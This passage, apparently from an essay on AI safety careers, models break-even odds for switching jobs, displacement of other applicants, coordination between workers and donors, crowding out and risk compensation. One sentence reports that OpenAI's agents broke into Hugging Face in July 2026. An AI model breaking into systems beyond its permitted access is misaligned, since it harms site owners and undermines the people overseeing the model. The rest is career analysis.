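The gain *g* is a bigger problem, because it is a small difference between large numbers. If the engineer's work would be worth $90,000 a year instead of $100,000, *g* falls from $22,000 to $12,000 and she needs a 5.8% chance. If it would be worth $150,000, she needs only 1%. She also needs a higher chance if she expects AI to become dangerous soon. MacKinlay suggests setting the discount rate by how many years the work will matter, so a rate of one third corresponds to three years. If she expects only the 12 to 18 months that Rodriguez fears, her break-even chance is between 6.3% and 9.5%.

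Hannah can use the same formula and count only what AI safety gains and loses. Her leave costs the field $75,000 a year in donations. If she would produce 2 units a year in direct work, she would beat her threshold of 1.5 by half a unit, worth $75,000 a year. With the engineer's other figures, she would then need only a 1.4% chance of success per application. If she would produce 1.6 units, she would need 6.9%. If she would otherwise have donated the savings she lives on, at $90,000 a year, these chances rise to 3.1% and 15% respectively.

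### What one more applicant adds

These figures include a gain to the field from Hannah's work, but someone else would usually have filled her job. MacKinlay wrote in a comment that, when planning his own career, he had not thought enough about who else would do the work. His model of the whole field has a fixed number of posts each year, and employers fill them with the best applicants. An extra applicant changes nothing unless she is good enough to be hired. If she is, she replaces the weakest person who would have been hired, and the field gains the difference between the two.

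The size of that difference depends on how ability varies. MacKinlay's thin-tailed case uses an exponential curve, on which people above any bar exceed it by the same average amount, equal to the output of the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant would produce $100,000 of impact a year and 240 people apply for 24 posts. The weakest person hired produces about $230,000 and the average one about $330,000. With 2,400 applicants for the same posts, the figures are about $460,000 and $560,000. The people hired are better, but so are the applicants they displaced, so a successful applicant still adds about $100,000 on average.

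His heavy-tailed case uses a Fréchet distribution, in which the people above the bar exceed it by more, on average, as the bar rises. An applicant's success against many others is then some evidence that she is one of the rare outstanding people, and the gap between her and the person she displaces is wide.

When there are many posts, the yearly gain from a successful applicant is the multiple of the average applicant's output shown in the table. The physicists' row uses a lognormal curve fitted to the spread in ability among the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied. The Fréchet row uses a shape parameter of 2, and a lower parameter means a heavier tail.

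| Applicants per post | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists' ability | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Exponential curve | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fréchet curve | 1.8 | 5.6 | 18 |

Even on MacKinlay's thin-tailed exponential curve, someone at the 99th percentile produces 6.6 times as much as the median person, compared with 2.9 times for the physicists. If safety researchers vary like the physicists, a newcomer who gets a job adds only about half of what an average applicant would produce. If that average is one unit a year, Hannah would add about half a unit by getting a job. Her donations already buy that much, so she would gain nothing to make up for the leave.

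MacKinlay's engineer gives up $78,000 a year in pay and donations when she takes the job. He concludes that in the thin-tailed case the attempt is a net loss for her however many people apply. That is right only if the average applicant would produce less than $78,000 a year. If the average is $100,000, she gains $22,000 a year, and the attempt is worthwhile if her chance of getting the job is above 3.2% per application.

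### How many people should try

Each failed attempt also costs the field money. MacKinlay counts the donations the applicant would have made but not her lost pay, since that is her own loss. For the engineer, half a year without donations comes to about $8,300 after discounting.

With 24 posts and an average output of $100,000, one more applicant adds $2.4 million a year divided by the number of applicants. Counted over three years, that gain covers the $8,300 cost until about 870 people are applying, or 36 for each post. After that, encouraging more people to apply does harm. On the Fréchet curve in the table, the same calculation puts the limit at about 10,000 applicants, and MacKinlay's figure for his heavy-tailed case is about 11,600. Advice organisations that urge everyone to apply could be right or badly wrong, depending on a curve that nobody has measured for AI safety.

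MacKinlay goes further and argues that too many people will apply. In his heavy-tailed case, he expects about 178,000 people to try when the best number is 11,600. He reasons that one more application costs the engineer only about $690, far less than the field loses when she fails.

This figure is much too high because he assumes that a single application is about as likely to succeed as a whole attempt. If 240 people compete for 24 posts, one attempt in ten succeeds. If each of their twelve applications also had a one-in-ten chance, about 170 of them would get jobs, even though there are only 24 posts.

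Without that assumption, six months of leave costs the engineer about $23,000 after discounting, and the field loses only $8,300 of that. If she credits herself only with what she adds, she will stop trying earlier than is best for the field. In the thin-tailed case with an average output of $100,000, she should try only if there are fewer than about three applicants per post, although the field does best with 36. If she credits herself with everything she would produce in the job, she will keep trying until there are about 55. So people in this example apply too often only when they ignore whom they would displace, and the excess is then about half the ideal number.

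### What employers and applicants know

MacKinlay assumes that employers see each applicant's ability perfectly and always choose the best. Structured interviews correlate with performance at 0.42, so employers who rank people by them capture less than half of the best applicants' advantage. If an extra applicant therefore adds only 42% as much, the ideal number of applicants per post falls proportionally in the thin-tailed case, from 36 to 15. In the heavy-tailed case, it falls by more than four-fifths, because a large pool is valuable there for the few extraordinary people it contains, and employers would often miss them.

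He leaves out the time employers spend reading applications, on the grounds that those who receive too many stop reading. That may be true, but an employer who stops reading can't also be choosing the best of all the applicants. If she reads only the first 200 applications, the 201st applicant has no chance and should not have taken leave.

MacKinlay also assumes that applicants know nothing about their own ability. Suppose instead that everyone in the bottom half of the 870 applicants knew it and stayed in their current jobs. Employers would hire the same 24 people, and the field would keep about $3.6 million in donations. But people misjudge themselves, and if one of the 24 underrates herself and never applies, the field loses about $100,000 a year, worth $300,000 over time. That is as much as 36 failed attempts cost. Telling each person where they stand is therefore a much better remedy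 than discouraging people at random.

Hannah knows she is stronger at coding than at research, so an average acceptance rate probably understates her chance of an engineering job and overstates her chance of a research post.

### Giving the money instead

If the engineer takes six months of leave and fails, she has spent $25,000. MacKinlay suggests that someone with doubtful prospects should stay at work and donate that sum. It would pay for two months of research at $150,000 a year for a researcher, and she would know without a model that it did some good.

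Suppose each application has a 3.2% chance of success, and that in the job she would add $100,000 a year more than the person she displaced. Counting only impact, and subtracting the donations she would no longer make, the attempt is worth about $72,000 on average. Her leave would end early if she got an offer, so its average cost after discounting is about $19,000. The attempt is therefore worth almost four times as much as donating the cost of the leave. It remains the better choice as long as she would add over $40,000 a year more than the person she displaced.

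But she would also be taking a $60,000 pay cut. If she is willing to live on that much less, she could stay in her old job and donate the difference as well. On average this adds about $53,000 to what she could donate, bringing the total to $72,000, exactly the value of the attempt. Someone who would otherwise donate the pay difference therefore needs to add $100,000 a year to justify trying, but only $40,000 if she would never donate it. Most people find it easier to accept a lower salary than to donate a large part of a high one every year, so their break-even point is nearer $40,000.

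MacKinlay's conclusion is stricter. He thinks a mid-career engineer should donate unless she has strong evidence both that ability is very heavy-tailed and that she is probably exceptional, though he allows that early-career applicants lose less by trying. A reader who donates only to animal welfare, but thinks he might be able to work on AI safety, pointed out that his attempt would take money from one cause and add work to another. MacKinlay replied that his model avoids this problem by expressing all impact in dollars, which requires a person to decide how much each cause is worth.

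### Finding out before leaving

The engineer can learn much of what she needs to know about her fit while she still has a salary. MacKinlay recommends applying for a few jobs first. In the earlier example, where her chance per application was either 6% or 1%, six applications from her current job would give her the same evidence as three months of leave. They would take some evenings, and if one succeeded she wouldn't need the leave.

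He also suggests applying for a grant to pay for the career change, and advises anyone turned down by a major funder not to quit. Suppose a funder says yes to 60% of people whose chance is 6% and to 20% of people whose chance is 1%. An applicant who gets the grant should raise her estimate from 3.5% to about 4.8%. One who doesn't should lower it to 2.7%, below the break-even point. A grant that covered half the cost of her leave would also halve her break-even point. But funders have few grantmakers, and a refusal may mean only that nobody had time to look closely, so it is weaker evidence than this example implies. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* adds that a grant pays for a mid-career change only after something else has prompted the person to consider one. The post says that the Lateral Workshop, the nearest thing to a programme designed for such people,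 had never run.

People can test their fit for a job by doing small amounts of it for pay. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes an idea for a service to match freelancers with AI safety organisations, which currently make little use of them. In a comment on it, Ben West, who hires generalists, doubts the common advice to write publicly to get noticed. He would rather see people clearly succeed at the thing they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. For Hannah, that could mean fixing a testing tool that safety researchers already use. If they adopt her changes, she learns that her work is useful to them, and she has something to show an employer.

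A test can also show that a person has picked the wrong job. In *deco's quick takes*, deco describes struggling to get excited about reading and writing papers, applying for funding and running experiments. Building systems and tools for researchers suited them better. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes exploring a late career change after twenty years at an urban planning firm. The writer spent about a year on this without leaving the job, because the workload had shrunk, and came up with four ideas, including directing philanthropic giving, operations work at AI safety organisations and starting something new. Few people have a job that leaves them so much time, but an engineer who can work four days a week for a few months has a similar chance to explore other work.

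Someone who has already left may do better to stop applying. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a full-time move into AI safety that began in March 2025, with about seven months spent mainly on applications for jobs and fellowships. It advises people in that position to start working on the problem directly, provided that they can motivate themselves and have enough money. In MacKinlay's terms, leave is then no longer a pure cost, because the work may have an impact even if no offer comes. But nobody supervises such work, and a beginner may not notice that it is useless. MacKinlay mentions two other ways to avoid competing for posts: an engineer can persuade her present employer to take AI safety seriously, or found an organisation and create new posts.

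Employers could also make it easier for people to test their fit. *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes joint recruitment, lists of candidates whom organisations have already assessed, and ways for employers and candidates to try each other out with less commitment. If ten nonprofits accepted one assessment, a candidate could prepare once, perhaps without leaving her job, and each employer would find people it would otherwise have missed. But if that assessment underrated a good candidate, all ten would reject her.

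### What applicants would need to know

In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer who tried and failed to move into AI safety advises readers to look for a good survey of people who have tried, rather than base their decisions on this account. Such a survey would have to follow everyone who started, because people who succeed are easier to find afterwards.

MacKinlay asks employers to publish how many people applied, were interviewed and received an offer for each kind of job and level of seniority. Hannah could then use the rate for mid-career engineers instead of one that includes students. Employers should also publish how many different people applied, since someone who applies to twenty organisations appears in twenty sets of figures and makes the competition look larger than it is. A rejected applicant would learn more from her rank than from a standard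 letter, because knowing that she came in the top quarter, or just below the last person hired, would help her decide whether to try again.

Organisations that give career advice could record how likely they thought each person was to succeed and publish the results. MacKinlay suggests the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, but it barely reflects errors in small probabilities, which matter most here. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 people a 10% chance and only three succeed. The score is 0.034, compared with 0.029 for an adviser who correctly said 3%. For applicants near the break-even point, the difference between 10% and 3% determines whether they should leave their jobs, so telling them that three people in a hundred succeeded would be more useful.

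To estimate the value of a large applicant pool, applicants would also need to know how well the hires performed. An employer that has run several hiring rounds could compare people hired from pools of 100 with people hired from pools of 500. If they perform about equally well, either ability is thin-tailed or the employer can't recognise exceptional people, and in both cases the extra 400 applicants could have kept working instead of applying.

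## When other people do not adjust to your choice

The best allocation puts Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, so it works only if Dave agrees to do research. 80,000 Hours also considers what Carlie should do if Dave takes outreach regardless of her choice. Only one person can be useful in outreach, so she would add nothing there but 2 units in research. She should therefore do research, although she would produce 7 units in outreach if Dave were not there. The pair then produces 6 units instead of 8.

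This answer assumes that Dave keeps the outreach job. If an employer had to choose between them, it would hire Carlie, and outreach would produce 7 units instead of 4. That gain of 3 is more than the 2 she would add in research, so she should apply for the outreach job even if Dave then does nothing useful. Competitive hiring can therefore partly replace coordination. It can't help when two people found similar nonprofits, or when the employer won't replace the person already in the job.

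Carlie may not know what Dave would do. Suppose he already has the outreach seat, and there is a chance *q* that he would move to research if she joined him. If she chose outreach, they would produce 8 units if he moved and 4 if he didn't, or 4 + 4*q* on average. If she chose research, they would produce 6. She should choose outreach only if she thinks he is more likely than not to move.

### What adjustment requires

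According to 80,000 Hours, how far a community adjusts depends on whether people hear which jobs need filling, are willing to act on that information, and agree about what helps. In a market, people can respond to a higher wage without agreeing about what helps. Without wages to guide them, people who want to do good have to rely on conversations, surveys and the judgement of hiring managers. *altruistic coordination*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the communication and trust involved can be hard to maintain.

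Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt met all three conditions when they decided who would run 80,000 Hours and who would earn money to fund it. They knew each other, wanted the same organisation to succeed, and were both willing to take either role, so they could compare the two arrangements. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, thinks that if both had earned to give, the organisation would never have existed, and if both had worked there, it would have struggled to raise money and grown more slowly. Instead, Matt earned to give, became one of its largest early donors, and gave several other new charities their first money.

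Todd can't observe what would have happened otherwise, and he is judging a decision that made him chief executive. Besides impact, both men wanted jobs they would enjoy and that would help their later careers. But the reasoning was simple enough to check, because two people can fill two jobs in only two ways. With ten people and ten jobs, there are more than 3.6 million ways, and an applicant usually doesn't know who most of the others are.

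People also misjudge how others will respond. Todd has seen someone turn down a job because they expected somebody else to take it. Somebody else did, but had to leave a similarly important job.

### Separate employers, different beliefs

AI safety is more like the case of the ten people than the case of Todd and Matt, because companies, governments and nonprofits hire separately. 80,000 Hours says that hiring managers in effective altruism already coordinate a little, because they don't want to hire someone who could do much more good elsewhere. But a manager at an AI company has less reason to send a good candidate to a nonprofit, and a civil servant may not know that the nonprofit is hiring.

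The information that does spread can be wrong. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models, but some company employees report having little more access than academics. If researchers compete for company jobs because of this belief, they are responding to one another, but the field may not allocate its researchers any better.

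Many people also won't take the role in which they have a comparative advantage. A comment on *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a 2018 forum post, cites a poll comparing two options: working for a nonprofit at $40,000, or earning $160,000 and donating half. About half of the respondents would have found the nonprofit job easier, though the higher-paid job would have left them with twice as much before tax. Hannah therefore can't assume that if she stops donating, someone in direct work with a talent for earning will replace her. If she is happy to give away half of a high salary, she is more unusual than the salary alone suggests.

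People in the field also disagree about what helps. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt objects to safety research at the leading AI companies. 80,000 Hours replied that it disagrees, and that working at these companies can be the best step for some of its readers, even in jobs unrelated to safety. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that technical research may raise P(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, unless the field does far more to influence policy. It suggests that individuals consider moving into policy work.

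This disagreement affects how Hannah should judge the effects of displacing someone. Suppose she takes a nonprofit job that Priya would otherwise have had, and Priya joins a safety team at an AI company instead. If Hannah thinks company research helps, Priya's new job is part of the good Hannah does by accepting. If Hannah agrees with Remmelt, Priya's new job is a harm, and it could be large enough to make Hannah keep her present job.

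80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends avoiding actions that a significant number of others in the community think are harmful, unless there are very strong reasons to take them. For risky actions, it suggests following the median view. 80,000 Hours' support for jobs at AI companies may conflict with this advice. It could reply that most of the field rejects Remmelt's view, but someone would have to survey the field to check.

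### When companies adjust

AI companies may respond to outside safety work by doing less of their own. A company has commercial reasons to stop its models from embarrassing it or harming customers, so it will pay for some safety research anyway. Suppose it would have paid for ten researcher-years of testing, and a nonprofit publishes one researcher-year of the same tests. The company can now pay for nine and spend the savings on making its models more capable, which leaves the total amount of testing unchanged. *notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this *crowding out*.

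Companies don't always respond this way. Outside work could lead a company to hire more safety staff, for example if a new test reveals a problem that it has to fix. Crowding out is most likely for work that companies would soon have done anyway, and much less likely for work with little commercial value to them, such as developing ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

Crowding out affects Hannah's donations as well as her own research. If companies cut their effort by 60% of whatever outsiders add, both are worth 40% as much, and her threshold stays at 1.5. But if her donations would fund treaty research, which companies wouldn't cut, while she would work on testing tools herself, she would need a *v* of 3.75. If she would work on treaties and her donations would fund testing tools, she would need only 0.6. So she should ask which kind of work each option would add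 to.

*Risk compensation* is a different response, in which people use a safer system more dangerously. Drivers may go faster in safer cars, for example. The post models a single AI company that chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*, after outsiders have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

*P* = e^(−*C* ÷ *S*),

where e is about 2.718. The company counts a catastrophe as 0 and survival as *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. It chooses the *C* that makes *P* × (*C* + *k*) as large as possible, which is *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. In the table, *k* is 1. The last column assumes that the company gains nothing from a *C* above 3.

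| Safety work, *S* | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, no limit | Same chance if *C* is at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

When there is no limit, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company responds by increasing capability so much that its overall risk rises. When there is a limit, safety work eventually helps, because the company no longer gains anything by taking more risk. In this model, safety work does harm only while fear of an accident keeps the company well below the capability it would otherwise choose.

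The post leaves open whether this describes AI. One commenter replied that companies weren't holding back much, so safety work was still simply good. The post predicted that this would change as systems became more powerful and dangerous. Companies have probably had more reason for caution since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, so the objection may be weaker now. The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which could stop the least worried company from pressing ahead.

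Risk compensation also takes time, and safety work reduces risk in the meantime. If companies took two years to respond, a safer system would keep its full benefit throughout the 12 to 18 months that Rodriguez fears.

### Trading places across causes

*Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that people should sometimes work on a cause they rank lower because they fit it better. In its example, Allison and Bettina are each better suited to the other's preferred cause. Allison cares most about animal suffering but has a doctorate in machine learning and experience in policy. Bettina is an economist and former farm animal activist who has come to think AI matters much more.

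Suppose each would produce 10 units in the cause that suits her and 5 in the one she prefers. If they swap, each cause gets 10 units instead of 5, so each woman does better by her own standards, even if she cares little about the other's cause. But if Allison switches and Bettina doesn't, AI gets 15 units and animals get nothing. Whatever Bettina does, animals get 5 more units if Allison stays. Bettina is in the same position with AI, so they face a prisoner's dilemma, and both may stay put although both would prefer the swap.

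In response to the objection that people don't make such trades, the post proposes a new norm in which the community admires people who work outside their favourite cause, and people who already do this say that they do. The post also suggests matching people for explicit swaps, though it notes that exchanging jobs is rarely practical. It is easier for a donor to compensate the cause that a person is leaving.

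The post also answers the objection that people work badly on a cause they don't believe in. Many members of the movement have changed causes at least once, so their motivation must be somewhat flexible. The writer expects that watching videos of factory farms would make her care more about animal work. One commenter was less confident, because they had struggled with motivation in public health even though they thought the work was valuable. The commenter now works on biological risks and thinks AI is the bigger problem, but finds the compromise easy because they see the two as close in importance. A trade between AI and animal welfare would be harder for someone who thinks one matters vastly more than the other.

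Other objections are harder to answer. If Bettina backs out after five years, Allison can't easily get back the years she put in. She may have become an expert in AI policy, while Bettina has learned management skills that are useful anywhere. A commenter therefore advised people to trade only if both sides would lose about as much by leaving. Another warned against switching without a definite partner, because each person who joins a popular cause also makes it look more important. Partners of similar ability are also hard to find, as are donors who will keep paying for as long as the person they fund stays.

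Allison could avoid most of these problems by donating part of her salary. One commenter suggested that she ask the AI organisation for higher pay and donate the extra. Suppose she would earn $70,000 at an animal charity and $150,000 in AI safety. If she lived on $70,000 either way, she could donate $80,000 a year, ignoring tax. Together with the $70,000 the charity would have paid her, that would fund two other people. If each produced as much as she would have, animals and AI would each get 10 units. This plan doesn't depend on Bettina keeping a promise, but the charity does need to find two suitable people to hire.

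### When everyone follows the same advice

Even people who share a goal can adjust too much. 80,000 Hours imagines a community that needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, but where 70% of members are best suited to research. In a group of 100, about 20 of those 70 should move to operations. If an adviser announces the shortage and 60 of the 70 move, the group has 90 people in operations and 10 in research. Each person who moved may have chosen sensibly, given the roles others held before the announcement.

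*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* describes job boards as a coarse signal for coordinating people, and public career advice has the same weakness. Thousands of readers can learn from it that a role is short of people, but they can't learn whether enough others have already responded. If the 70 had no idea who was best suited to operations, each could move with a probability of two in seven, and usually between 16 and 24 would go. It would be better if the 20 who would lose least moved. An employer can do some of this sorting if people apply before they retrain, because those it turns down still have their old jobs, unlike the people who left theirs before FTX collapsed.

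Advice also goes out of date while people act on it. A commenter on the 2018 post recalled that the reported shortage had moved from web developers to AI strategy researchers and then to operations staff. Another described someone who is 50% better than a colleague at operations and 75% better at research, but goes into operations because the movement is short of people there. Later, someone better at operations joins, and the first person has lost years of research experience. A third commenter replied that the movement had better operations staff in the meantime, which might be worth the loss.

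Rodriguez's appeal to move into AI safety now could cause the same problem, since many people hear it at once. 80,000 Hours estimates that even if a whole community agreed on the most important problem, only about 40% of its members should work on it. The rest would work on other problems, explore neglected ones or compare priorities. 80,000 Hours says its figures could easily be ten points too high or low, but a listener who already works in biosecurity still shouldn't assume that the appeal applies to her.

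Donors can also all wait to see whether somebody else will fund a nonprofit, and its leaders may then spend months raising money. 80,000 Hours recommends that interested donors each cover a share of the gap in proportion to their yearly giving. Suppose Hannah and another donor, who gives $150,000 a year, both want to fund a nonprofit that needs $60,000. Under this rule, Hannah would offer $20,000 and the other donor $40,000. The split works only if both donors follow the rule.

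### Choosing whom to compare with

People often judge their comparative advantage against their friends, because they can see what their friends do. But friends tend to resemble each other. If Hannah is better at machine learning than five out of six applicants for a job, and her average friend is just as good, she will seem ordinary among her friends. She may decide against research, although she would be a strong candidate. Conversely, the best programmer in an office of accountants may overestimate how well she would do against other engineers.

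Hannah's friends may include a few of the people who could do or fund the work in her place, but they are a poor sample of that group. 80,000 Hours recommends using surveys of the community's skills instead of impressions, although the survey it links to is from 2019.

The right comparison group also depends on who could do the job. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* points out that the world already has many development economists working for international organisations, so a movement member who becomes one adds less. In AI safety, an applicant for a finance job should compare herself with accountants in general, while an applicant to run a research programme should compare herself mainly with people who already know the field.

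As a community grows, its members will probably become more like the general population, so 80,000 Hours suggests learning skills that are rare among people in general. One commenter estimated that if effective altruism grew tenfold, it would need about ten times as many operations staff but only two to five times as many founders. Someone with a gift for starting organisations should therefore probably use it early.

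### How much to rely on other people

Hannah can follow 80,000 Hours' advice to start from her single-player advantage by splitting her effect into what she adds if nobody moves and what other people's moves would add. If *q* is the chance that those moves happen, the job is worth

what she adds herself + *q* × what the others add by moving.

In the earlier example with Priya and Tom, Hannah adds 0.2 units herself by taking the job, and the others' moves add 1.1 if Tom ends up in a post that would otherwise stay empty. If the probability of that is *q*, the job is worth 0.2 + 1.1*q*. Her donations are worth 0.5, so she should take the job if *q* is above about 27%.

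The same person can use different values of *q* for different groups. Within a small team that shares its plans, *q* may be close to 1, and members should divide the work by comparative advantage, as Todd and Matt did. Among applicants to different AI safety nonprofits, it is probably much lower. For the unknown people at companies or in government who might respond to Hannah's choice, a value near zero is safer, so she should decide almost entirely by her single-player advantage. Nobody has measured *q* for any of these groups, but Hannah can sometimes find out what one person is likely to do. If the nonprofit's hiring manager tells her that Priya already has another offer in AI safety, Hannah can treat Priya's move as nearly certain.
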